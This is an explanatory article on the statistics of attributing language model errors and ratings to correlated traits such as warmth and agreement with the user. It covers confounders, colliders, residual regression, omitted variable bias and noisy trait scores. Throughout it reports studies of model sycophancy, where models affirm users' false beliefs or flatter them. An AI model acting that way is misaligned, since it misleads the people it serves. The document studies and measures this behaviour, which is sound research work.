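# Attributing language model outputs to correlated traits when confounders are only partly controlled

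## Why correlated traits are hard to tell apart

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who evaluate these models usually describe them by their behavioural traits, which are measurable tendencies of a model or properties of its text, such as how warm it sounds, how readily it agrees with the user, or how long its answers are. Attribution is the claim that a stated share of some outcome, such as an error rate or a rating, is due to one trait and not to the others that accompany it. Such claims are difficult to support because traits tend to occur together.

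Suppose a company runs a chatbot and finds in its logs that warmer replies contain more factual errors. The warm replies also side with the user more often, including when the user is wrong, so the logs are consistent with either warmth or agreement causing the errors. If warmth is the cause, the company should make the bot more neutral and accept that some people will enjoy it less. If agreement is the cause, it can leave the tone alone and train the bot to contradict people politely. This combination of traits is realistic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly, and the models made more errors and affirmed more false beliefs.

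### Two kinds of attribution

"Which trait is responsible?" can be a question about readers or a question about the model.

Questions about readers concern the effect that one property of a given text has on people or on an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares model outputs). *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) gives the example of machine-written texts that contain both inaccuracies and inflammatory language. If readers react badly, an analyst who ignores the inflammatory language cannot tell whether to remove it, the inaccuracies or both.

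To answer questions about the model, evaluators must identify which of its dispositions produced a behaviour, but they cannot observe dispositions directly. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes dispositions as latent, meaning that evaluators infer them from patterns of behaviour across many prompts and contexts. Asking the model is a poor substitute for this, because models in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) could, on a questionnaire, endorse thinking before acting and still often recommend impulsive actions.

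The same behaviour can also have different causes. A model that tells a user "yes, 18 − 12 is 5" may be deferring to the user, or it may be unable to subtract. Only the first is sycophancy, which usually means excessive agreement with the user or flattery. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, rule out ignorance by analysing only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the same filter and reports that sycophancy tended to be higher in languages in which a model had answered more questions correctly to begin with, a pattern that ignorance does not easily explain. Traits that look alike or often occur together can also have different mechanisms. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement with a mistaken user and agreement with a correct one, which can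 look identical in the output, have separate representations inside the model, and that they could change one with little effect on the other.

Warm wording may make readers trust a wrong reply more, even if the model's disposition to warmth did not cause the error. The wording's effect on readers is therefore a separate question from the disposition's effect on the reply's accuracy.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

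In a causal diagram each factor is a point and each influence is an arrow from cause to effect.

A confounder influences both the trait and the outcome, which creates an association between them. For example, if sad messages from users make a model's replies both warmer and more prone to error, but warmth itself doesn't cause errors, warm replies will still contain more errors. The association disappears if the evaluator controls for sadness, or holds it fixed, by comparing only replies to equally sad messages.

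A mediator is a factor that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. If warmth makes a model agree more, and agreeing more leads to errors, then warmth causes errors through agreement. An evaluator who compares only replies with equal agreement will miss this effect. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, add that controlling for something the mediator influences hides part of the effect. Here, a count of phrases like "you're right" would be an example.

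A collider is a factor that two other factors both affect, and holding it fixed creates a false association between them. Suppose half of a bot's replies are warm, half are correct, and the two properties are independent. Users click "thumbs up" whenever a reply is warm or correct, and the evaluator studies only the replies with a thumbs up. Every cold reply in that sample is correct, because a cold reply gets a thumbs up only if it is correct, while half of the warm ones are wrong. Warmth therefore appears to make replies less accurate, but only because of how the sample was selected. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the same effect in a hospital, where two independent diseases become negatively correlated among the patients if either one is enough for admission.

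Statistical output does not show which of these roles a factor plays. According to *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), leaving out any of the three kinds of factor can shift a regression coefficient, but an analyst who wants to estimate the full causal effect should control only for confounders. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* mainly warns that bad controls can leave an estimate further from the truth than no controls.

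Reply length can be either a confounder or a mediator when an evaluator tests whether warmth raises the score that an LLM judge gives. If some of the bots work under a strict word limit that removes friendly phrases and also lowers their scores, length is a confounder and the evaluator should hold it fixed. If the friendly phrases make the replies longer and the judge scores long replies higher, length is a mediator, and whether to hold it fixed depends on the evaluator's purpose. Someone deciding whether to deploy a warm bot wants the total effect, including the effect of the added length, and should not control for length. Holding length fixed suits someone who suspects that the judge rewards length itself and wants to measure the effect of the wording alone.

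This second person has a further problem, because thoroughness also makes replies longer. Of two replies with the same word count, the one with more sympathy has less room for content. Holding length fixed therefore makes warm replies look thin: length is a collider between warmth and thoroughness as well as a mediator. (The stakes are sometimes modest. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, holding length fixed moved the estimated effect of warmth training on errors from 7.43 percentage points to 6.99.)

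### Total, isolated and natural effects

The total effect of a trait is the change in the outcome when the trait changes and everything that depends on it changes too. The isolated effect is the change in the outcome when the trait changes but the distribution of the rest of the text stays the same.

Lin and colleagues make the isolated effect exact by splitting a text into the trait of interest, present (1) or absent (0), and everything else. Write Y(1, rest) for a reader's reaction to a text with the trait and Y(0, rest) for the reaction to the same text without it. The isolated effect is the average of

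Y(1, rest) − Y(0, rest)

where "rest" comes from a single distribution for both terms. The analyst has to choose that distribution: all the replies in the log, say, or only the warm ones. The choice changes the answer whenever warmth does more harm in some kinds of reply than in others.

The natural effect, by contrast, lets the rest of the text vary as it usually does, so it includes the effect of whatever tends to accompany the trait, whether or not the trait caused it. *Text-Transport* (2023) targets the natural effect on the ground that optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion and that the effect of optimism without positive emotion is hard to interpret. This is reasonable for learning how people respond to optimistic texts as they exist, but the natural effect is little help to a developer who must decide which of two traits to train away.

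### How closely the traits move together

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 open-weight models each play 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated every persona's agreeableness on a 40-item questionnaire. It also answered, in character, 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement. Across personas, agreeableness had a significant positive correlation with the rate of agreement with the user in nine of the 13 models. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B, but only 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B and −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B. It could not be computed for Qwen 3 0.6B, which agreed with every message under every persona.

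A correlation also does not measure how much one variable changes with another. GPT-OSS 20B agreed at nearly the same rate in every role (a standard deviation of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1), so its negative correlation corresponds to a drop of only roughly 0.07 from the least to the most agreeable persona the questionnaire allows. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding rise is about 0.35.

Even the 0.87 correlation is weak evidence that agreeableness causes sycophancy. The same model produced both scores from the same short description, and a phrase like "accommodating mediator" could raise the questionnaire score and the rate of agreement separately. Nine of the models also agreed with users less when playing a persona than when playing none. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.36 without a persona to an average of 0.05 with one. The correlation among personas is therefore a poor guide to what happens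 when a developer gives a persona to a bot that had none. It is also unclear whether agreeableness is the trait to watch. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports preliminary results from a few small models in which the internal representation of sycophancy aligns most closely with that of extraversion.

People's ratings of a chatbot's traits are also correlated. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot that had been instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them, and then rated the chatbot. In two samples of just under 300 people each, rated sycophancy correlated with perceived empathy at 0.32 and 0.24, and with perceived agreeableness at 0.47 and 0.26.

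The sycophancy scale has three parts, which correlate differently with empathy. Excitement correlated with empathy at 0.45 in both samples, and uncritical agreement at 0.34 in both. Obsequiousness, which covers flattery and eagerness to please, showed no correlation distinguishable from zero (0.09 and −0.06). An evaluator who controls for empathy would therefore remove a good deal of the variation in excitement but almost none of the variation in obsequiousness.

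Some of the correlation between traits in an automated evaluation may come from the judge. On the five-point scale, people rated the sycophantic chatbot about 0.4 points more excited than the challenging one. Three LLM judges scored the larger pool of conversations that the human samples came from. They rated the sycophantic chatbot around two points more excited, almost as large as the difference in their scores for uncritical agreement.

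### A worked example with known answers

Invented numbers are useful here, because they allow a check of each method against the truth. Let A be the warmth of a reply and B its agreement with the user, both standardised (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.6. Let Y be the reply's error score, with variance 1. The true effect of warmth is 0 and that of agreement is 0.5:

Y = 0 × A + 0.5 × B + e

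Here e stands for all other influences on errors. It is unrelated to A and B and has variance 0.75. Something in the model's training raised both traits, and neither trait causes the other.

An evaluator who scores only warmth will find that a reply one standard deviation warmer has an error score 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 standard deviations higher, though warmth causes none of this increase. Adding agreement to the regression reduces the coefficient of warmth to 0 and gives the correct coefficient of 0.5 for agreement. Strictly speaking, the confounder is the unmeasured influence in training. But agreement lies on the only path from that influence to the errors, and Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for such a factor also removes the bias.

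If warmth instead caused agreement, with a strength of 0.6, and agreement caused errors as before, every correlation in the data would stay the same. But the total effect of warmth would be 0.3, so the evaluator who looked only at warmth would be right, and the 0 from the regression with both traits would be the isolated effect. The evaluator can't tell which diagram is true from more logs of the same kind, and needs an experiment or some knowledge of how the traits arose.

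### Three ways in which control is incomplete

Even with the right diagram, an evaluator may have no measurement of a factor that matters, like the person in the worked example who never scored agreement and reports 0.3. For questions about readers, random assignment is a partial remedy. Lin and colleagues point out that many datasets assign texts to annotators at random, which removes confounding from outside the text, such as a tendency of anxious people to seek out reassuring replies. Random assignment does not separate properties inside the text that occur together. Sometimes the evaluator has a stand-in for the missing factor, such as the emoji in a message for the user's mood. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) calls such variables "surrogate confounders" and states that they can reduce the bias but never help to eliminate it.

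A trait score can also be misleading because it reflects how a model uses the rating scale rather than the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that contains pairs of opposites such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A respondent who has the trait should rate one kind of item high and the other low. Among 20,993 people, the average answers to the two kinds correlated negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Among the models, the correlations ran from +0.61 to +0.81, because models that favoured high numbers did so whatever the item was about. This preference for one end of the scale accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people.

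Suppose a model tends to choose high numbers on questionnaires, and an evaluator scores its warmth and agreement using only items where a high number indicates more of the trait. The preference for high numbers raises both scores, so they correlate even if the traits do not. Controlling for the agreement score then mostly controls for that preference, and real agreement still confounds the result. Shah and colleagues used equal numbers of items scored in opposite directions, which cancels a constant preference. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adopts a check from the social sciences in which each trait is measured in several ways. Measures of the same trait should converge and remain distinguishable from measures of other traits.

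Correlated traits may rarely occur apart. Overlap means that texts with and without the trait both occur at every value of the controls. If every warm reply also agrees with the user, the evaluator has no replies that isolate the effect of warmth without agreement. Near-failures of overlap are more common, and they increase the number of replies needed. If warmth and agreement have a correlation of 0.6, holding agreement fixed leaves 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the variance of warmth to learn from. At 0.95 it leaves just under 10%, so the evaluator needs about ten times as many replies as with unrelated traits to reach the same precision.

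Adding controls to cover unmeasured factors tends to reduce overlap. The more the controls capture about a text, the easier it is to predict from them whether the text is warm, and the fewer texts remain that differ in warmth but match on everything else.

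## Residual-control regression

Residual-control regression estimates a trait's effect from the part of the trait that the measured controls do not predict. Suppose an evaluator has scored a log of replies for warmth (A), agreement with the user (B) and errors (Y), and wants the effect of warmth with agreement controlled. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts warmth from agreement, and subtract each reply's predicted warmth from its actual warmth. The remainder is the residual: how much warmer the reply is than replies with that level of agreement usually are.
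2. Do the same for errors: predict them from agreement and keep the residual.
3. Regress the error residuals on the warmth residuals. The slope is the estimated effect of warmth.

In the worked example, agreement and warmth have a correlation of 0.6, agreement has an effect of 0.5 on errors, and warmth has no effect on errors. An agreement score of B predicts a warmth score of 0.6 × B and an error score of 0.5 × B. A reply with an agreement score of 1, a warmth score of 1.5 and an error score of 0.7 therefore has a warmth residual of 0.9 and an error residual of 0.2. Across many replies the two residuals are unrelated, so the slope is 0, which matches warmth's true effect.

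### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

Most analysts skip these steps and regress errors on warmth and agreement together. According to the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, the coefficient of warmth is exactly the same either way. To see why, write the joint regression as

Y = a × A + b × B + e

and replace every variable with its residual after prediction from B. Agreement predicts itself perfectly, so its residual is 0 and the middle term disappears. The error term e stays as it was, because a fitted regression leaves it uncorrelated with B. What remains is a regression of the error residuals on the warmth residuals, with slope a. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states the theorem for whole populations as well as for samples, so it also covers invented correlations like those in the worked example.

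The theorem does not guarantee that an estimated effect is causal. In *Linear Model and Extensions*, Ding (2024) points out that it is pure algebra and cannot hold anything constant. Here, "holding agreement constant" means subtracting a straight-line prediction based on agreement, while the evaluator has never seen the same reply with only its warmth changed.

Step 2 is optional if the evaluator needs only the coefficient, because once warmth is residualised, the raw error scores give the same slope as the error residuals. Skipping step 2 does affect the standard error, because it leaves the wrong residuals in the final regression (Ding, 2020, *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*). In the worked example, the unexplained variance would be 1 instead of 0.75, and the standard error would be about 15% too large. Doing all three steps by hand can also give the wrong standard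 error, because the last regression does not count the controls from the first two as estimated parameters. With 200 replies and 50 controls, the usual standard error is about 14% too small unless the evaluator corrects for this.

### What leaving a trait out does

Now suppose the evaluator never scored agreement. Agreement still varies with warmth, and a regression of one on the other splits it into two parts:

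B = d × A + u

Here d is the slope and u is the part of agreement that is unrelated to warmth. Substituting this into the joint regression gives

Y = (a + b × d) × A + (b × u + e)

The second bracket is unrelated to A, so a regression on warmth alone returns a + b × d. The omitted variable bias is b × d, the effect of the omitted trait multiplied by how much that trait rises with the measured one. In the worked example, the bias is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which is the entire false effect of warmth. Controlling for a noisy measure of agreement usually removes only part of this bias.

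The bias can also hide a real effect. If warmth raised errors by 0.3, thoroughness lowered them by 0.5, and the two traits had a correlation of 0.6, a regression on warmth alone would give an estimated effect of 0.

If the regression already contains some controls, the formula still holds, but d becomes the slope of the omitted trait on warmth after adjustment for those controls. Controlling for more confounders doesn't guarantee a smaller error unless the evaluator controls for all of them. Suppose warmth has no effect on errors and has a correlation of 0.6 with both agreement and thoroughness, which are unrelated to each other. Agreement raises errors by 0.5 and thoroughness lowers them by 0.5. With no controls, the two biases cancel and the regression correctly returns 0. If the evaluator controls only for agreement, the estimate becomes −0.47, and warmth appears to prevent errors. This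 happens because the control removes the variation that warmth shares with agreement. The remaining variation in warmth is more closely related to thoroughness, so d for thoroughness rises from 0.6 to 0.94.

### Residualising only the outcome

Computing an "agreement-adjusted error score" for each reply and then checking whether it rises with warmth gives the wrong coefficient, because this residualises the outcome but not the trait.

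Let the true effects now be 0.2 for warmth and 0.4 for agreement, with the same correlation of 0.6. A regression of errors on agreement alone has a slope of 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, because agreement picks up part of the effect of warmth. The adjusted score is then

Y − 0.52 × B = 0.2 × (A − 0.6 × B) + e

Regressing the residual on A gives 0.2 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.128 instead of 0.20. The estimate is multiplied by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the trait's variance that the controls predict. At a correlation of 0.9, the same real effect would be estimated as 0.038, which an evaluator might well dismiss.

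The first step also overstates the effect of agreement, so the order of the steps can decide which trait looks more important:

| Procedure | Warmth (true effect 0.20) | Agreement (true effect 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint regression | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Agreement first, then warmth on the remainder | 0.128 | 0.52 |
| Warmth first, then agreement on the remainder | 0.44 | 0.256 |

Testing on simulated data where warmth has no effect will not reveal the mistake, because the shortcut correctly returns 0 in that case.

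Other fields have had trouble with this. *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001) found that researchers compared groups on residuals in 8% of the papers that the *Journal of Animal Ecology* published in 1999. A separate paper with the same main title, by Freckleton (2002), criticised using such residuals as a substitute for multiple regression. In astronomy, *Biases from Non-Simultaneous Regression with Correlated Covariates* (2021) derives the same first-step bias for supernova data. The remedy is to fit the traits together or to residualise the trait as well.

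### Collinearity and shared variance

Traits are collinear when one is nearly predictable from the others. Collinearity does not bias a correctly specified regression, but it makes the estimates imprecise. Ding writes the variance of a coefficient as the variance it would have with no other traits in the regression, multiplied by

1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is again the share of the trait's variance that the other variables predict. This multiplier is the variance inflation factor. With 400 replies and an unexplained variance of 0.75, the 95% interval for the effect of warmth extends about 0.08 to each side if warmth and agreement are unrelated. It extends 0.11 if their correlation is 0.6, and 0.27 if it is 0.95. In the last case an evaluator who finds exactly no effect of warmth still can't rule out an effect half as large as that of agreement.

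Also, in samples where the estimated effect of warmth is too high, the estimated effect of agreement tends to be too low. The sum of the two coefficients is therefore much more precise than either one. At a correlation of 0.95, its interval is only ±0.09. With such a log, we can estimate fairly precisely what happens when both traits rise together, but we learn very little about how to divide the effect between them. Dropping one trait narrows the interval for the other but introduces omitted variable bias.

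Even with unlimited data, the *share* of an outcome attributed to one trait can depend on the order in which correlated traits enter the regression. With the earlier effects of 0.2 for warmth and 0.4 for agreement, and an error score whose variance is 1, the two traits together explain 29.6% of that variance. The part of warmth that agreement does not predict explains 2.6%, and the part of agreement that warmth does not predict explains 10.2%. The other 16.8% cannot be assigned to either trait alone because it comes from their correlation. An analyst who enters warmth first credits it with all of the shared part and reports 19.4%, while one who enters it last reports 2.6%. Both describe the same data correctly. The coefficients in a joint regression do not depend on the order, so they are safer to report.

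### When a straight line is the wrong control

A regression removes only the kind of relationship its formula contains. Suppose graders score agreement as 0, 1 or 2, with a third of replies at each level. At levels 0 and 1, 20% of replies are warm and 10% contain an error. At level 2, where the model endorses everything the user wrote, 80% are warm and 40% contain an error. Within each level, warm replies are as likely to contain an error as other replies.

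Warm replies in this log have an error rate 16.7 percentage points higher than cold ones. Controlling for the agreement score as a single number reduces the gap to 5.6 points. A third of the confounding remains, even though the evaluator measured the confounder perfectly, because both warmth and errors jump at level 2 and a straight line cannot fit the jump. Giving each level its own term in the regression brings the estimate to 0. The right form is much harder to find for a control with many dimensions, such as a numerical representation of the whole text.

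A regression with separate terms for each level of the confounder still has only one coefficient for warmth, which is a problem if the effect of warmth differs between levels. Ding shows that this coefficient is a weighted average that gives more weight to groups in which the trait is more evenly split. Suppose half of the replies agree with the user, 90% of those are warm, and warmth raises their error rate by 10 percentage points. In the other half, 50% are warm and warmth has no effect on the error rate. The average effect over all replies is 5 points, but the regression returns about 2.6 because the agreeing group has few cold replies and so gets little weight. A regression that lets the effect of warmth vary with agreement, with the effects then averaged over all replies, avoids this weighting.

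### Keeping only highly rated transcripts

The size of the false association that comes from controlling for a collider follows from the same arithmetic. Let warmth and errors be unrelated, and let users give higher ratings to replies that are warm and to replies with few errors, so that the rating has a correlation of 0.5 with warmth and −0.5 with errors. With standardised variables, the coefficient of warmth after controlling for the rating is the correlation of warmth with errors, minus the product of their correlations with the rating, divided by the variance of warmth that the rating does not predict:

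(0 − 0.5 × (−0.5)) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

This false effect is slightly larger than the 0.30 that came from leaving out agreement altogether.

Keeping only well-rated conversations, as in the earlier thumbs-up example, partly controls for the rating. If the scores are normally distributed, keeping the better-rated half produces a false effect of 0.19, and keeping the top tenth produces 0.26. Collecting more transcripts in the same way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the false effect. The evaluator needs the unfiltered log, or at least a random sample of the conversations the filter removed.

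### Personality scores and benchmark results

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) used regression to relate models' personality scores to their performance. They trained 11 variants of the open-weight model Llama-3-8B on different mixtures of text, such as legal documents or biomedical papers. The variants and the original model then answered a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

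For each pair of traits, the method fits performance on both scores, leaving out the other three traits, and treats each coefficient as the partial effect of one trait with the other controlled. Wang and colleagues describe the Big Five as orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated, but the scores they published are clearly correlated across the 12 models: 0.62 for openness and conscientiousness, 0.59 for conscientiousness and extraversion, and 0.58 for openness and extraversion. If the traits were uncorrelated among the models, d would be 0, the omission would cause no bias, and the pairing would be unnecessary because each trait would have the same coefficient alone. With these correlations, a regression on openness and conscientiousness would add about 0.34 times any effect of extraversion, in standardised units, to the openness coefficient and 0.38 times that effect to the conscientiousness coefficient.

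With only 12 models, entering all five traits into the regression is not much of a solution. Ding discusses a simulation in which predictors unrelated to the outcome still appear to explain much of it when there are many of them relative to the sample size. By the same formula, five meaningless traits would appear to explain 5/11, or 45%, of the variance in performance on average, and two would appear to explain 18%.

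Most of the findings that Wang and colleagues discuss are correlations with single traits. Extraversion correlated with MMLU-Pro scores at 0.43 in science and technology and 0.48 in social science. They suggest that extraversion may be a proxy for verbosity, with talkative models writing out more of their reasoning. This hypothesis treats verbosity as an omitted variable, and counting the words in each answer would be a first step in testing it.

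The paper's data support a simpler explanation. The extra training seems to have lowered both extraversion and performance, which makes it a confounder. The original model, which did not have this training, had the highest extraversion score of the 12 models and the highest score in both subject areas. When only the 11 variants with extra training are compared, the correlation between extraversion and performance falls from 0.43 to −0.06 in science and technology and from 0.48 to 0.11 in social science.

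### What human raters reward

An older and much larger application is the preference regression in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether the human ratings used to train chatbots reward sycophancy. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which a person had marked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs, and each comparison was coded as +1, 0 or −1. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from all the features together.

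The regression correctly predicted the preferred reply in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Individual features changed a reply's probability of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was more predictive.

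Sharma and colleagues found collinearity between two features, agreement with beliefs the user stated and agreement with beliefs the user only implied. Their estimates had a correlation of about -0.3, the strongest of any pair, so Sharma and colleagues sensibly reported the combined effect. They also repeated the regression on six subsets of the data, and again with one feature left out at a time. Agreement ranked near the top in all of these regressions. Leaving out known features shows roughly how omitting a similar factor would affect the results, but bounding the influence of an unfamiliar factor requires a different calculation.

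The features include conciseness and rigour but not length, so length may still confound the estimate. They also include how engaging and persuasive a reply is. If people find a reply more engaging because it agrees with them, engagement is a mediator, and the estimate is closer to agreement's isolated effect on human choices than to its total effect.

More seriously, the 2023 regression omits whether the user was right. Both replies in a pair answer the same user, so this factor is the same for both and drops out of a regression on their differences. It can matter only by changing the effect of agreement, but the regression had a single coefficient for agreement, whether the user was right or wrong.

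*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same dataset and two others, grading both the agreeableness of the replies and the validity of the user's claims. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims in the other datasets, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

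Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple account, in which raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them, is weaker than it looked. This seems right for the average preference, since much of it is for agreeing with people who are right. But raters in the Anthropic data also favoured agreement on contested moral questions, by 14.7 points, and the gaps are not adjusted for other features such as writing quality. The 2026 comparison separates right users from wrong ones but controls for less about the replies than the 2023 regression, which included many features and averaged over both groups.

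### Traits that never occur apart

Sometimes no regression can separate two traits. Suppose a model flatters only users who seek validation, and an evaluator collects 500 sycophantic transcripts, all with these users, and 500 honest ones, all with other users. Afterwards, 30% of the users in the first group hold a false belief about the topic, compared with 10% in the second. No regression on these transcripts can show whether the sycophancy caused the difference or whether people who seek validation are more likely to hold false beliefs anyway.

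The two columns of data are identical, so the type of user predicts sycophancy perfectly. Every residual in step 1 is therefore 0, and step 3 has no variation from which to estimate an effect. In the joint regression, an effect of 20 points for sycophancy and 0 for the user fits as well as 0 and 20, or 35 and −15. The data determine only the sum of the two effects, and ten times as many transcripts of the same kind would not change this.

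Software may still report a result. Some programs drop one of the two columns, which assigns all 20 points to the other. Ridge regression, a variant that penalises large coefficients, splits the effect evenly and reports a little under 10 points for each. The even split comes entirely from the penalty, which for a given total is smallest when the two coefficients are equal. Similarly, a classifier trained to detect sycophancy on these transcripts may learn to recognise validation-seeking users instead, and then miss sycophancy toward anyone else.

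A few exceptions make the regression possible, but the estimate is still unreliable. If 10 of the 1,000 transcripts break the pattern, five in each direction, the correlation between the traits is 0.98 and the variance inflation factor is about 25. Those 10 transcripts account for 99% of the residual variation in sycophancy, so the estimate depends almost entirely on them and on whatever else was unusual about them. For a more reliable estimate, the evaluator has to deliberately produce more sycophantic replies to users who did not ask for validation and more honest replies to users who did.

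## Trait scores measured with error

In the worked example so far, the evaluator could control for agreement itself. In practice, the evaluator has only an agreement score from an LLM judge, a questionnaire or a human rater, and every such score reflects both the trait and measurement error. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from the trait rather than error.

### What a noisy control leaves behind

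Suppose an agreement score has a reliability of 0.7 and its measurement errors are random. Replies with the same score still differ in how much they actually agree with the user. Warm replies generally agree more, so a warm reply with a score of 1 probably agrees more than a cold reply with the same score. The regression counts the mistakes caused by this unmeasured difference as an effect of warmth.

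The earlier formula for omitted variable bias, b × d, gives the size of the mistake. Here d is the slope of real agreement on warmth among replies with the same agreement score:

1. Warmth and agreement have a covariance of 0.6. Holding the score fixed removes 70% of it and leaves 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.
2. Holding the score fixed also removes the part of warmth that the score predicts, which is 0.36 × 0.7 = 25% of its variance. That leaves 0.75.
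3. The slope d is therefore 0.18 / 0.75 = 0.24. Multiplying it by agreement's effect of 0.5 gives the false coefficient of warmth.

In one line:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.36 × 0.7) ≈ 0.12

Controlling for a score with a reliability of 0.7 removes only 60% of the bias, reducing the false effect from 0.30 to 0.12. At a reliability of 0.9 the false effect would be 0.04, and at 0.5 it would be 0.18. The score removes less of the bias when the traits are more closely related. If warmth and agreement had a correlation of 0.9, a score with a reliability of 0.7 would leave 69% of the bias in place. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) describes this problem for text classifiers, where controlling for a machine's prediction of a confounder leaves the result confounded.

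More data makes the false effect more likely to appear significant, because the estimate stays at 0.12 while the confidence interval around it narrows until it excludes the true value of 0. With 100 transcripts, the standard error of the warmth coefficient is about 0.10 and the expected t value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) is about 1.2. An evaluator would call the false effect significant about 21% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. With 1,000 transcripts, the expected t value is 3.6 and the false positive rate is about 95%.

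Random error in the outcome only makes the estimates less precise, whereas random error in the warmth score shrinks the coefficient of warmth, including any real effect. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) reanalysed a study in which speeches on topics associated with women drew fewer reactions. Correcting for error in the machine-generated topic scores increased most of the estimated effects by 50 to 100%.

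### False positives in the social sciences

Psychologists often claim that one trait predicts an outcome "over and above" another. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, argue that many of these claims are probably spurious, because the regressions control only for scores that measure the traits with error.

They simulate a summer in which hot days increase both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Instead of the temperature, the analyst has people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40 (typical of a single questionnaire item). In one sample of 120 days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the heat ratings reduced it to 0.33, still highly significant, while controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. In 10,000 repetitions, the analysis with heat ratings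 produced a spurious effect 92% of the time.

Westfall and Yarkoni also derived false positive rates for a range of typical studies. In each row below, the confounder fully explains the association, and the predictor and the confounder have equally reliable scores.

| Sample size | Correlation of confounder with predictor and outcome | False positives, reliability 0.8 | False positives, reliability 0.4 |
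|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

These rates are lower than 92% because the confounding is weaker than in the ice cream example and the predictor is noisy too. The table probably understates the effect of sample size, since the rates rise even though the confounding gets weaker from row to row. Language model evaluations can easily reach the sample sizes in the bottom rows.

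False positives usually peak when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Above that range the control works better, and below it the scores are so noisy that the analyst rarely detects any association, true or false.

A related mistake is to conclude that two traits are distinct because both scores predict the outcome in a joint regression. Two noisy scores of a single trait will do the same, since each contains information about the trait that the other lacks. With reliabilities of 0.8, a correlation of 0.5 between the trait and the outcome, and 300 observations, Westfall and Yarkoni put the false positive rate above 65%. Separate effects of "warmth" and "friendliness" may therefore reflect a single trait.

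### LLM judges as instruments

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared trait ratings from LLM judges with ratings from people. The study gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and collected 2,500 of their replies to everyday prompts. Three LLM judges rated all the replies on five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

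One of the traits was verbosity, defined as unrequested elaboration, such as disclaimers and offers to continue, rather than length. Across models, the judges' verbosity ratings still correlated at 0.87 with average word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. An evaluator who used this judge score to control for unrequested elaboration would mostly be controlling for length.

The contrast with people is less clear than it looks from the two correlations, because the human averages were noisy. Contreras estimates their reliability for verbosity at 0.31, so they cannot be expected to correlate with anything at more than √0.31 = 0.56. Dividing the human correlation of 0.44 by 0.56 gives 0.79, which is not far from the judges' 0.87. The judges' ratings track length closely, but it is uncertain how much less closely people's impressions do.

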